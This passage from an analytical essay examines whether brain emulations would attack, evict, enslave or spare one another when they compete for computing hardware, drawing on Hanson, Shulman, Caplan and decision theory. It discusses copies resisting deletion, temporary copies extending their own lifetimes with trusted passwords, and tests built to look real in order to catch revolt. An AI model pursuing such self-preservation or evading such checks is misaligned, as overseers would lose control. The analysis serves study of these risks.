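| 1 percent | 625 |
| Zero or less | Never |

An attacker can fail often and still come out ahead if it loses little with each failure and keeps what it gains from each success. Victims hurt the attacker more by recovering their machines quickly than by only making the first break-in harder, because recovery raises *r* and can turn the attacker's growth into decline.

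The argument also depends on the assumption that nobody else is stealing. If a thousand equal holders all robbed one another at the same rate, each would lose about as much as it gained, and none would dominate except by luck. One holder can compound its gains only if it is better at attacking than the others or starts before they do. Because an early start can be an advantage, even a peaceful holder has reason to worry about who will move first.

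### If defence grows with the capacity defended

In the example, a large holding is as easy to rob as a small one. Suppose instead that all the other holders pool their capacity for defence, and that an attack's chance of success equals the attacker's share of the world's capacity. An attacker with one thousandth of that capacity would then succeed about once in a thousand attempts. An attacker with share *x* gains *x*² per round on average, so one that starts with a thousandth needs about a thousand rounds to pass half. If defenders took back 0.2 percent of its holdings each round, its share would shrink from the start.

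But the same rule gives little protection against an attacker that is already large. A holder that starts with 20 percent passes 50 percent in four rounds, even if it loses 0.2 percent of its holdings each time. Pooled defence thus shifts the danger from small thieves to the largest holder. Bostrom and Shulman expect something similar in a contest for the resources of outer space, where they think a race to grow until one side has overwhelming military dominance may be more likely than an immediate attack with heavy losses. Coercion may take few resources once somebody has won the race, and therefore be more attractive, so a world that looked peaceful throughout the race could still end in conquest.

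This result depends on pooling. If each holder defends itself alone and every fight between two units is even, the attacker seizes half a unit each round for every unit it holds, and it has more than half of all the units after 16 rounds.

It is also doubtful that more capacity always means better defence. Unlike a thousand guards, a thousand machines with the same flaw are no harder to overcome than one, apart from the time it takes to send the attack. In the 2015 interview Eckersley said that a monoculture, meaning a large number of systems with identical security, can be very hard to break into if people have invested heavily in it, but that one break-in compromises every system. Instead of needing nine rounds, an attacker might fail against a monoculture for years and then take everything in one round.

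Dividing the world's machines among ten unrelated designs would limit a single flaw to about a tenth of them. But an attacker would have ten designs to search for flaws, and the defenders would have to spread their effort over all ten. Eckersley considered it an open question whether such variety makes systems safer overall. Variety does help against compounding, though, because an attacker who has broken one design must start again on the next.

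### If the victims switch their machines off

An attacker gains computing time from seized hardware because the hardware keeps running. If the owner cuts the power the moment an intruder takes over, the intruder gains no computing time, and *a* falls to zero. If operators shut down only nine out of every ten seized machines before the attacker can use them, its holdings still grow by 10 percent a round and pass half of the total after 66 rounds. To stop the growth, the operators would also have to shut down a tenth of the attacker's existing holdings in every round.

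*Computing Under Occupation*, a paper on computer security, considers how defenders could keep working after a hostile force has taken control of the world's personal computers, and how they could destroy the machines' economic value to the attacker without badly damaging their own resources. The second problem would be harder for owners of emulations, because their resources include the people on the machines. Cutting the power ends every emulation running there, permanently if it has no backup elsewhere. An owner might hesitate to do that in response to an alarm that could be false.

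Backups that no network can reach would make it easier to decide on a shutdown. Eckersley recommended keeping spare versions of critical systems physically disconnected, as good practice with or without AI. If every emulation had a recent copy in such a store, those shut down would lose some memories and some income, and the attacker would gain nothing. But emulations that barely earn enough to keep running could be evicted because of the lost income, so somebody would have to insure them against that loss.

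The remaining difficulty is speed. A human guard can reach the main switch in a few minutes, which is soon enough if each round of the attack takes days but far too late if it takes seconds. An automatic circuit breaker would be fast enough, but then anyone who wanted Ben shut down for reasons other than taking his processors could do so by setting off the alarm.

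## The case that property and contract would keep the peace

Hanson expects emulations to lose their machines often, but mostly without a fight. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could keep the peace among emulations as they already do among people, most of whom don't rob their neighbours even when they could. An emulation that ran out of money would give up its machine under a contract it had accepted in advance.

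### Agreeing to the end in advance

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes "life deals", in which an emulation agrees to start with certain resources and agrees that its life "will end when it can no longer pay to live". Suppose somebody offers to pay for a copy of Ben. The copy would start with a rented machine and some savings, and the machine's owner could end it once it could no longer pay the rent. Ben accepts these terms before a technician copies him, so the copy wakes up remembering that he accepted.

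Hanson compares emulations to farmers, who long risked starving if their land yielded too little and often lost out to more efficient neighbours. Emulations would have one advantage over a farmer's child, because a mind could be asked before it was copied whether the risk was acceptable. Hanson grants that such deals would favour people who accept them peacefully, but thinks this would take much less selection than breeding minds devoted to a group.

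A copy whose money is running out might still break the deal. In his 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse to lend to any emulation if one of its copies had purposely defaulted, or lend to a whole family of copies at once. Ben's copy would then have a reason to keep the deal even in his last hour, if he cared about the other Bens.

### Protection against strangers

Hanson argues that copies of one person would need property rights because copies of other people could rob or enslave them. Copies of the same person may be less tempted to rob one another than strangers are, so perhaps they could do without property among themselves. But once a system of rights exists, he argues, applying it among them too would take little effort compared with making them all share the same values.

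This assumes that somebody can build a system that works against strangers. Extending it to copies may also cost more than Hanson allows. A new copy of Ben knows all of Ben's passwords and answers security questions as Ben would. Ben would have to change them each time he was copied, or his bank would have to rely on something that copying doesn't duplicate, such as a key built into the hardware.

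In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) expects most emulations to fear mind theft because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. In 1994 he had imagined that pirates might turn one stolen copy into millions of hidden slaves, and that emulations might prefer bodies whose skulls destroy the brain if anyone breaks in. By 2016 he thought they would have many strategies for avoiding theft. Surveillance and tiny identity tags could help protect property, and an archived copy of a suspect could show what the suspect had known and intended.

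Hanson also writes that "well-designed computers can be secure from theft, assault, and disease". In an audit of five of the book's pages for Econlib, Bryan Caplan, an economist at the same university, quotes this line and asks why viruses wouldn't harm emulations the way germs harm us. Hanson's claim is true of well-designed computers, but the case for conflict is based on the insecure computers that people actually use.

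### Why revolt might be rare

Most societies contain groups that could take over by force if their members acted together. Hanson's example is short people, who could kill all the tall people. They don't, because another group, such as blond people, might be killed next, and because some of their close friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, and between slaves and their owners. Hanson therefore advised letting emulations live, work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else, and warned that treating them as property might be especially unwise.

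Some of the developments he later forecast would make that integration harder. He expects copies of the same person, which he calls a clan, to trust one another more than we trust our families and to discriminate against less common clans. He also thinks cities may separate into districts that run at different speeds. Clan and speed would then divide emulations much as nation and class divide people.

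*The Age of Em* gives reasons to expect both more and less war. Hanson expects poverty to make emulations more warlike and age to make them less so, since most would have lived 50 subjective years or more. Most of the population would live in a few huge cities, which would probably mean fewer small wars but more big ones. A soldier with a backup would not need to fear death, but war would still destroy the hardware that everyone lives on.

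Ordinary humans would own much of that hardware at first, but Hanson gives them only "a reasonable hope" of keeping it. He thinks emulations may be reluctant to rob humans if both depend on the same laws and banks. Caplan replied that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that a reasonable hope is quite different from telling people not to worry. The 40 percent figure is based on about a hundred generations of emulations per human year. If emulations ran at five times human speed, a human year would hold only a fifth of a 25-year generation, and the same risk per generation would give a chance of about 0.1 percent per year.

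### How eviction moves computing time

Carl Shulman's *“Evicting” brain emulations*, a 2008 post on Hanson's blog, gives an example of how lawful eviction would work. One of Google's server farms holds millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, all expert in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, who know the new one, offer to do the work more cheaply.

Suppose a machine rents for $100 an hour and an Alice earns $105 on it. A Bob would earn $120, so the Bobs bid the rent up to $110. Each Alice now loses $5 an hour, so one with $1,000 saved can last 200 hours. When her savings run out, the owner ends her lease and rents the machine to a Bob. The machine then produces $15 an hour more than before, and nobody has spent anything on attack or defence.

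Theft can move a machine to someone who earns less with it. A thief who could earn only $60 an hour on Alice's machine could never outbid her, but would still gain by stealing it, because the thief would pay no rent. Bob also gets the whole machine, but he pays full price, so he has no particular reason to want Alice gone if he can rent another machine at the same price.

Eviction needs an enforcer who can stop a program against its will. The enforcer could also stop programs that have paid and take their computing time, so somebody has to watch the enforcer.

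To keep the peace, property and contract also require accurate records of who has paid for what. Otherwise, Ann could get Ben lawfully evicted by stealing so many of his computing hours that he misses his rent. A court could prevent this only if its records showed who had actually used the hours and it gave Ben time to complain.

An emulation short of money might avoid eviction by running more slowly. Scott Alexander gives an example in his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*. If a year at full speed costs $100, an emulation with $10 can buy a bond that pays 1 percent and use the ten cents of yearly interest to run at a thousandth of full speed. It could continue indefinitely, experiencing about one week every twenty years. Hanson also expects slow retirement to be very cheap, but he warns that a slow retiree would live only as long as the civilisation around it stayed stable.

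Retiring to a slower speed would be expensive on hardware like today's. An emulation has to store its state however slowly it runs, and the storage alone might cost $60,000 a month, as estimated earlier. Paying for that out of interest at 1 percent a year would take savings of $72 million. Until storage costs far less, most emulations that can't pay their rent won't be able to afford to retire at any speed.

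Finally, eviction without violence needs an Alice who doesn't resist.

### Minds with nothing to lose

Shulman doubts that the Alices would accept eviction peacefully. They are a close-knit group of millions, and they know that the owner will soon evict them all. They might turn to politics or violence for the money they need to survive, and they could find allies among the many other emulations who expect the same fate. Small differences in productivity decide who can afford a machine, so each change in training methods could price out another large group. Most of the profits would go to the investors who paid for the hardware and the training. Shulman notes that the power to use force often depends more on numbers, ability and access to weapons than on legal ownership. He concludes that the emulations would probably seize the investors' property unless somebody had a reliable way to make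 them obey.

The condition for profitable deletion given earlier, *p* × *s* × *V* > *K* + *F*, shows why an emulation facing eviction is so dangerous. On the machine with three emulations, $200,000 in expected penalties left Ann with an expected loss of $10,000. But if the owner is going to end her tomorrow, a fine no longer deters her. *F* falls to zero, and the same attack now has an expected gain of $190,000 and perhaps gives her another day of life.

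Hanson replied the next day that people in poor cultures have accepted starvation, killing of the old and even genocide without living under totalitarian rule. When life is cheap, he wrote, death is cheap too. He returned to the point in *Ems Like Alters?*, which compares the copies in a clan to the separate personalities of someone with multiple personality disorder. He says doctors routinely get rid of such personalities and the public accepts it, because the personalities are easy to create and add little to the body's productivity. Both examples suggest that a society of emulations could get used to evictions, but they are much weaker evidence about whether Alice would resist her own.

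His practical suggestions answer Shulman better. Owners could build tracking devices into the hardware to find and disable a body due for repossession. They could introduce each new model slowly and avoid putting copies that would become obsolete at the same time on neighbouring machines, which would make it harder for the Alices to revolt all at once. They could train a clan in several trades so that the end of one trade wouldn't threaten all its members. They could also let other Alices own the machines and carry out the evictions.

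Another suggestion is to choose emulations that have not revolted in simulations. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson adds that emulations would agree to tests they could not tell from reality. If Alice found the machine's controls unguarded, she would suspect a test and leave them alone. The more unusual the chance to revolt, the more it would look like a test. This could work well against a lone rebel, but less well if a thousand neighbours were already visibly revolting.

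Shulman agreed that such methods might work, but argued that anyone who can make whole lineages submit to their own destruction could use the same control to produce a population that conquers the world for its master. Hanson thought this step far too large, since we already repossess cars and check job candidates' work histories without becoming totalitarian. He seems right that the two kinds of obedience differ, because an Alice who honours her lease need not be willing to attack strangers on command. However, whoever runs tests that can select for peaceful tenants could also use them to select for obedient soldiers.

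The Alices could also try voting for help. In a 2006 online debate with Hanson, the bioethicist James Hughes called for a guaranteed basic income and for rules to slow the change. Hanson replied that wages could stay far above the cost of creating an emulation only if somebody prevented the vast majority of emulations from existing. An income paid to every emulation would have the same problem, because anybody could claim a second income by making a copy. A payment to each clan might avoid this, although each member of a clan of a billion would get very little.

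### Copies made for an hour

Most emulations in *The Age of Em* are temporary copies that Hanson calls "spurs". Each is made at the start of a working day to do a task, often one that takes about an hour, and then retires or ends. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, though the original doesn't learn from their work. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a spur as forgetting rather than death, just as they would see the loss of memories since a backup.

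Ronald Bailey's review for Reason, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, questions Hanson's claim that deleting a copy made a few hours ago is usually a rather small loss. Bailey sees a "huge potential source of conflict" in ending these copies, called spurs, because each is a fully aware mind with its own identity. But he concedes that spurs would have only the energy and computing time they needed for their tasks, which would leave them little chance to plan an escape.

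A small budget limits how long a spur can think but not what it has permission to do. Hanson expects leaders to put spurs in positions of high trust, and expects police to use them to search private records. Such a spur might hold the password to a whole data centre. It would need only seconds to change its own end time, and its original may have worked out how to do so before the spur was copied.

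Employers could check for this by starting a thousand spurs from the same saved state, giving each the real password or a convincing fake, and counting how many tried to stay alive. If none did, the true rate would probably be below about 0.3 percent. An employer running a million spurs a day could still face up to 3,000 attempts a day, so it would need far larger tests or would have to keep dangerous passwords away from most spurs.

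### If people owned the emulations

Caplan expects a much grimmer peace. In a 2016 post, he argues that a large majority of emulations would probably be slaves in effect. Most humans wouldn't see emulations as human, and the law wouldn't treat them as human either. Humans would at first control which brains to copy and where the copies woke up, so they could choose docile people and enslave their copies. An owner usually can't tell how hard a slave can work, but copying would solve this. The owner could make a few dozen copies, tell them to excel or die, and then threaten all later copies with pain if they fell short of what the first group achieved. Caplan sees no reason for humans to lose control later, and little reason to fear an organised rebellion by minds chosen for docility.

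Under such a system nobody would need Alice's consent to evict her, because she would own no property and sign no contracts. The law could still protect computing time. If Ann deleted Ben, Ben's owner would sue Ann's owner for property damage. But making emulations docile would not stop one owner from attacking another, and Caplan's emulations would be less likely than Hanson's to refuse an order to steal.

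Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will. He also thinks that threats of pain motivate only routine and physical work, and that nobody would get more out of the world's few hundred most productive people by torturing them.

*The Future of Slavery* adds an argument from economic history. Hanson distinguishes owners who control everything a slave does from owners who leave a slave some freedom and income, and from lenders who only collect a debt. He finds that full control suited plantations and mines, while complex jobs went better when the worker had some discretion. Most emulations would have complex jobs, so he thinks a debt would serve an investor about as well as ownership. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) replied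 that Hanson's review of the literature was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. He discussed Hanson's statement that slaves were usually a minority, around 10 percent in ancient Rome and the American South. The 1860 census counted roughly a third of the people in the slave states as slaves.

The argument from low wages is better and doesn't depend on that history. If an emulation's surplus is only 5 percent, slavery would be profitable only if guards, locks and lost motivation cost less than that. A lender who takes most of the surplus as interest would earn nearly as much without those costs.

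Alexander describes how this calculation could change once a brain is software. An employer might gain control of the emulation's reward centres and make it want nothing but its work. The employer would need no guards, and the emulation might even be better motivated, so both of Hanson's economic arguments would fail. Hanson himself allows that attitudes to slavery could change, and that copies of one productive slave could fill a whole sector of the economy. Economics alone, then, doesn't rule out Caplan's outcome. Preventing it would require laws against owning emulations and tampering with their motives, passed before anyone copied the first slave.

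### Whether the agreement binds a changed copy

If emulations remain free to sign contracts, Hanson's case rests on a promise that the copy remembers making. For a spur that lasts an hour, that promise is about as strong as a promise can be. The spur has changed no more since signing than anyone changes in an hour, and if its original lives on, very little is lost when the spur ends.

After ten years the copy may have a spouse, friends and opinions that Ben never had, and Ben could not have weighed their loss when he signed. Hanson says it isn't clear whether identity fades gradually or in steps as copies grow apart, so his theory gives no date on which the promise lapses. A mortgage signed at 30 still binds the borrower at 50, but foreclosure takes the house and leaves the borrower alive. Modern courts also won't enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, even if he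 signed it freely.

Hanson argued to Shulman that possible people would prefer a chance at a short life to no life. This may well be true, but it shows only that the copy gained from the deal. Children usually gain from being born too, but we don't let their parents set a date for their death.

Ben also has a conflict of interest. If he keeps the fee and only his copy can face eviction, he has accepted a risk that will fall on someone else, even though the copy remembers accepting it. The two could share the risk by drawing lots after the copying to decide who gets which life. Ben would then have good reason to read the terms carefully, because he might wake up as either party. Alexander imagines a similar arrangement for retirement, in which thousands of copies pool their savings and all but one randomly chosen copy disappear.

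Prior consent therefore does much to justify ending Bailey's spurs, but much less to justify ending Shulman's Alices, who might have worked for years before the new language arrived. The Alices also have the most to lose and the most time to organise. Their lenders could ask them to renew the agreement every year and promise slow retirement to any who refused. That would make loans more expensive, at least until storage became cheap. Hanson expects cultures that can do without such guarantees to have a substantial competitive advantage, so the fairer contract might not survive unless the law required it everywhere.

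## The case that groups of copies would act as one

A contract can settle when an emulation has to give up its machine, but somebody may have to enforce it if Alice wants to stay. If she did not mind deletion, she would have no reason to resist. Shulman argues that competition would favour emulations who feel this way, and that they would form superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members are ready to accept deletion for the group's aims.

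Shulman compared such groups to social insects in a talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010). A worker bee can die for her hive without ending her family's line, because the queen passes on the family's genes. Similarly, a copy can accept deletion if its group can start another from a saved state. The talk dealt with software workers in general, so the argument also covers AI systems that their owners can copy.

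### What a group gains from members who accept deletion

One gain comes from doing each short task with a fresh copy of an emulation at its most alert, as described earlier. Suppose a worker sleeps 8 hours a day and averages two thirds of her best output while awake. She produces in a day what she could do in 10.7 hours at her peak. A series of fresh copies on the same machine would produce 24 hours' worth, or 2.25 times as much. These numbers are invented, but Shulman thinks the method might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. For longer tasks, the group could save a copy once it had learned what the task required, and start later copies from that state.

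Hanson's spurs would achieve much of this by contract, but a superorganism could run experiments that few individuals would agree to. It could teach a million copies of one person by different methods, keep the best pupils as templates for the next generation and delete the rest. It could alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so the group would have to delete the failures to free computing time for new attempts. Some discoveries would work only on that person's brain, so rivals could not use them and the group's lead would grow.

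Deletion would also keep the members loyal. The group could test a saved emulation by staging situations and observing its software directly until the group was sure of its motives. Every copy would start with those motives. If each copy accepted deletion after a limited time, none would live long enough for experience to change its motives. Such a group could keep its wages up by agreeing to limit how many copies it made, and it wouldn't need a court to enforce the agreement.

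When wages barely cover the cost of a machine, even modestly higher productivity would let such a group outbid ordinary emulations, just as the Bobs outbid the Alices. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily become a majority of emulations in an unregulated market.

A government could forbid the practice, but Shulman doubts that bans would survive competition between countries. He notes that an emulation economy might double every few weeks or less. If two economies started at the same size and one doubled every three weeks and the other every four, the faster one would be about 20 times as large as the slower one after a year. Countries with a ban might drop it to keep up, or a country without one might impose its own values on them.

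### Why a copy might accept deletion

Some people already hold views that would make deletion easier to accept. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is that memories, intentions and character carry over to a later person, whether or not that person is strictly the same one.

Philosophers are divided about personal identity. In a 2020 survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), 43.7 percent of those who answered the question on personal identity accepted or leaned towards a psychological view. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere from new matter. About 35 percent thought the traveller would survive, and 40 percent thought the traveller would die.

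Using the teletransporter is like moving an emulation to another machine, but members of a superorganism must accept more than that. If Ben's copy is deleted after a day's work, nobody inherits its memories of that day. Shulman acknowledges that the teletransporter question covers only a person's later selves, not "copy-siblings".

A copy might also accept deletion even if it believed this would kill it. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to give her life for her country might do so a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her projects. Someone who wants only to do as much good as possible might accept being replaced by an emulation who would do more.

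Even a selfish person might want unselfish copies. Suppose Ann is about to split into two and cares equally about both of her future selves. If one robbed the other, the victim would lose whatever the thief gained, and the fight would waste some of what they had. Ann therefore has a reason to make each copy care about the other as much as about itself. Shulman expects emulations to develop psychological training for this purpose.

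Selection would also push groups of copies toward acting as one. Oesterheld expects strong selection against emulations who refuse to make short-lived copies. Those who remain would probably still want at least one copy to survive, but might not care much which. They might think that clans rather than individuals matter morally, much as many people care about preserving a species even if that means sacrificing some of its members. Oesterheld considers such forecasts very uncertain, and says they should shift anyone's probabilities by single percentage points at most.

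### Peace inside the group and danger outside it

Members of a superorganism have no motive to steal computing time from one another. If Ann and Ben both care only about what the group achieves, Ann gains nothing by taking an hour of computing time from Ben unless she could make better use of it, and in that case he would give it to her, even if that meant ending himself. Deletions would be common but voluntary. The group would still need to guard against outsiders and against any member whose values had changed.

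Outsiders would have more to fear from such a group than from the same number of individuals. Under proportional shares, its members would count one another's gains from a deletion as their own. Punishment would also deter them less. A member who expects to be deleted this evening, like an Alice facing eviction, has little to fear from a court, so the court would have to fine the group or confiscate its machines.

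As an example, Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could completely destroy the other by striking first, but the victim's retaliation would destroy 90 percent of the aggressor's inhabitants. If those inhabitants care about their own survival, a 90 percent chance of death is a disaster for each of them. A superorganism, however, could replace its lost members as it built new hardware with the spoils of war. For its members, Shulman writes, the loss would be "no worse than the normal deletion and replacement of everyday affairs".

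The aggressor's population would have to grow tenfold to return to its old size. That takes about 3.3 doublings, or just under seven weeks if the population doubled every two weeks.

But some things might deter even a superorganism. Saved states can't replace chip factories or power stations, so recovery would take far longer if the retaliation destroyed those. A third power could also attack while the winner was at a tenth of its strength. The contrast with self-concerned emulations is also weaker if those emulations have backups in a safe place. Most would then face a long wait for hardware, with no guarantee that anyone would pay to restart them, which is still a strong reason not to attack, though a weaker one than certain death.

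Shulman also describes how superorganisms could keep order. A state could staff its army, civil service and police with billions of copies of one saved emulation, possibly enough for one to watch every other resident. It could use the copies to protect a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent. Shulman thinks joint teams of inspectors could even enforce treaties between superorganisms.

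### Hanson's doubts about shared values

In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he thinks keeping copies' values the same would take more resources than Shulman supposes. He guesses that Shulman imagines a mind's values as a small file that would take almost no resources to install in every part of a large system. Hanson doubts that anyone could separate a large mind's values so neatly from the rest of it. Copies' values may change as they adapt to different work, and finding and correcting every change could take a lot of resources.

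Resetting the copies would stop this drift, but would also erase what they had learned. Suppose three copies of Ben have spent a year working, one as a surgeon, one as a tax lawyer and one as a bridge engineer. Each is now far better at its own job than the others, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all three skills. If the group keeps only one version, it has to choose the one with the best average performance, which may be much worse at each job than the specialist. Hanson therefore expects less innovation from a group that works this way. The group could keep a separate saved state for each trade, but the more versions it keeps, the less sure it can be that they all want the same things.

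Competition between superorganisms could also make their values less stable. Shulman himself warns that a group might have to adopt changes that raise productivity but risk insanity or altered values, because if it fell behind, it might no longer earn enough to live on.

Hanson also argues that shared values are neither necessary nor sufficient for good coordination. Two copies with the same aims may both answer one client and leave another waiting. Strangers with different aims often work together through prices and contracts, and Hanson thinks these could provide most of the gains Shulman describes. He adds that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams. Making them more loyal would probably weaken some other quality, such as mental agility.

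He thinks experience suggests that shared values work best on a small scale. A single brain is more unified than a family or a species, and a firm is more unified than a nation. He concludes that emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than ours, but that Shulman's argument does not show these would span a civilisation. However, no firm has ever been able to reset its staff to a saved state every evening, so the history of firms may be a poor guide to groups that can.

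Hanson's view is closer to this case than it first appears. He accepts that all the workers in a trade would probably be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that they would coordinate "a bit better" for that reason. According to Oesterheld, Hanson expects something like a thousand clans to dominate the emulation world. In a population of ten billion, the average clan would then have about ten million members. If a clan of that size acted as one, it could be dangerous to others without being close to ruling the world.

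A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that shared values help only if they are the right ones. If every copy believes that the individual comes first, they share a principle, but each wants to save itself.

### Whether two selfish copies would spare each other

Copies who care only for themselves might still spare each other because they think alike. Suppose Ann made a copy of herself an hour ago, and each now runs on half a machine. At noon each has to decide whether to attack the other, without knowing what the other has decided. The table uses invented numbers to show how much computing time Ann ends up with, counting half the machine as 1.

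| Ann's choice | If her copy spares her | If her copy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spare | 1 | 0 |
| Attack | 2 | 0.6 |

If both attack, each gets only 0.6 because the fight disables part of the machine. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

Let *p* be the chance that the two choose alike. If Ann spares her copy, she can expect

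*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

If she attacks, she can expect

*p* × 0.6 + (1 − *p*) × 2 = 2 − 1.4*p*.

Sparing is better than attacking when *p* is greater than 2/2.4, or about 0.83. When *p* is 0.9, sparing is worth 0.9 and attacking is worth 0.74. When *p* is 0.7, sparing is worth 0.7 and attacking is worth 1.02.

How alike the players need to be depends on how much each can gain by betrayal. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) describes a game in which each player can take a thousand dollars at a cost of a million to the other. By the same kind of calculation, leaving the money is better if the players have more than a 50.05 percent chance of choosing alike. Two copies on one machine have to be much more alike, because a copy who steals the other's computing time doubles her own.

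The argument for sparing works only if Ann's decision to attack would be a sign that her copy had decided to attack too. Copies can usually behave alike without meeting this condition. Suppose each is peaceful by temperament and spares the other 95 percent of the time, independently of what the other does. Their choices will match about 90 percent of the time. But if Ann attacks, her copy will probably still spare her, so she can expect 1.93 from attacking and 0.95 from sparing.

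A person's choice is usually weak evidence of what a stranger will choose. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) finds that in a prisoner's dilemma where neither player knows much about how the other decides, cooperation may be the better choice if each treats her own choice as evidence of the other's. Recent copies have far better grounds for doing so. Oesterheld expects especially strong correlations between copies who shared all their experiences until recently. He adds in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that small differences, such as a forgotten childhood memory, hardly matter as long as they don't affect the reasoning behind the choice.

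The correlation is no use to Ann once she knows what her copy has done. If she learns that it has spared her, attacking brings her 2 instead of 1, and her choice gives her no further evidence about the copy. Real thefts are often like this, because the thief can watch the victim before acting.

The opportunity may also come to only one of them. If Ann finds the administrator's password and her copy doesn't, the copy has no matching decision to make. They might still have wanted a rule for such cases before either knew who would find it. If the rule were to steal, each would have an even chance of ending up with two shares of computing time or none. That averages one share, the same as if the rule were to spare the other. Sparing is therefore the better rule only because it avoids using resources on an attack and the risk of ending up with nothing. That risk may be reason enough for someone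 who dreads deletion. Oesterheld thinks people should act on a rule they would have chosen in advance, even after they learn that they would gain by breaking it.

### Why a causal decision theorist would attack

Causal decision theory judges an act by its effects. Ann's choice is a sign of what her copy will do, but it doesn't change the chance, *q*, that the copy spares her. Sparing is worth *q*, and attacking is worth 0.6 + 1.4*q*. Attacking is better by 0.6 + 0.4*q*, so a causal decision theorist attacks whatever *q* is.

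The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than evidence of one. Lewis says he would betray the other player no matter how similar they were or how certain he was that they would make the same choice.

Two copies who reason like Lewis get 0.6 each, while two who spare each other get 1 each. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) takes this as proof that causal theory gives the wrong answer, and recommends cooperating even with an opponent who is only 90 percent likely to act the same way. Causal theorists reply that some situations reward irrational people. They say Ann would always have been better off attacking, given what her copy actually did.

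Others doubt that Ann could attack her copy while the copy spares her. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes that she should choose as if she were settling what their shared way of deciding will produce. If the copies are exact and their circumstances identical, one can't attack while the other spares it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) finds a similar limit for programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate too, so no opponent can betray it while it cooperates. Nobody knows how to prove such a thing about a human brain, and Ann's copy has had an hour to become slightly different from her. A lone attack is therefore possible among emulations, and the case that copies would act as one depends on how unlikely such an attack is.

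Oesterheld points out that experiments can't settle the dispute. If Ann spares her copy and gets 1, a causal theorist will say she could have had 2, and nobody can observe what she would have got had she chosen otherwise.

How actual emulations would act depends partly on whose brains they copy. Lewis showed that the prisoner's dilemma between like-minded players is a form of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a visible thousand behind. In a survey by Bourget and Chalmers, 39 percent of philosophers said they would take both the box and the thousand, as causal decision theory recommends, 31 percent said they would take only the box, and the rest gave other answers.

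Experiments with humans give little reason to expect that emulations would naturally spare their copies. Oesterheld recounts how the writer Douglas Hofstadter put a similar dilemma to 20 friends and colleagues, hoping they would see that rational people must all reach the same answer. Fourteen betrayed the others. In an experiment by Shafir and Tversky, 97 percent of players betrayed their opponent when they knew the opponent had betrayed them, and 84 percent did when they knew the opponent had cooperated. Only 63 percent did when they didn't know what the opponent had chosen. This could mean that some people treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's, though the usual explanation is that they are being irrational. None of these players faced a copy of themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how high *p* would be between Ann and her copy.

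### Committing before the copy exists

A causal decision theorist can avoid the problem by acting early. If Ann knows on Monday that she will be copied on Tuesday, any change she makes to her character on Monday will affect both people who wake up. Oesterheld argues that she should therefore commit in advance to cooperating with her copies, even if she doesn't care about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article similarly allows that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition even if the acts it leads to are irrational in themselves.

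The commitment has to be hard to break, because by Wednesday each copy will have a causal reason to break it. It doesn't bind copies Ann made before Monday, since nothing she does now can change how they think. A clan whose members split off at different times might therefore include some who are bound to spare one another and others who are not.

Clans that spare their own members would also grow faster. If copies mostly deal with their own clan, and each clan multiplies in proportion to the computing time its members keep, a clan whose members get 1 each would grow 1.67 times as much per round as one whose members fight and get 0.6 each. If the two started out equal, the first would be almost 13 times as large as the other after five rounds. This selection doesn't require anyone to understand decision theory, since an instinct to cooperate only with close copies would work just as well.

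Emulations might therefore learn to cooperate with their near-copies quickly. But Oesterheld suspects that reasoning about correlated choices may not matter much in practice, because most cooperation has more ordinary causes. People who expect to meet again can reward good treatment and punish bad treatment. Deletion weakens this incentive, since a victim without a backup can't retaliate. Still, Ann would have to consider how the rest of her clan would react, since they might fear that she would delete one of them next.

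## What programs that already compete for processors show

Nobody can yet test whether two emulations on one machine would spare each other. But programmers have set simpler programs against one another inside a shared computer since 1984, criminals now do it for money, and researchers have begun to do it with language models. None of these programs reproduces a human brain, so they are weak evidence of how much emulations would fear deletion or trust their copies. They are better evidence of how the rule for dividing computing time changes what an attacker can gain.

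### Stolen turns in Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which computing time stands in for energy and memory for living space. Ray, a biologist, started it with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. He made the copying slightly unreliable, so the copies varied and could evolve. He calls these programs creatures.

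Tierra's operating system allocates processor time, giving each creature a short turn in rotation. Once memory is about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing creatures from the top of a list. Newborns join at the bottom. A creature moves up when it executes an instruction that produces an error, and down when it succeeds at one of two difficult instructions, so the reaper mostly removes old and faulty creatures.

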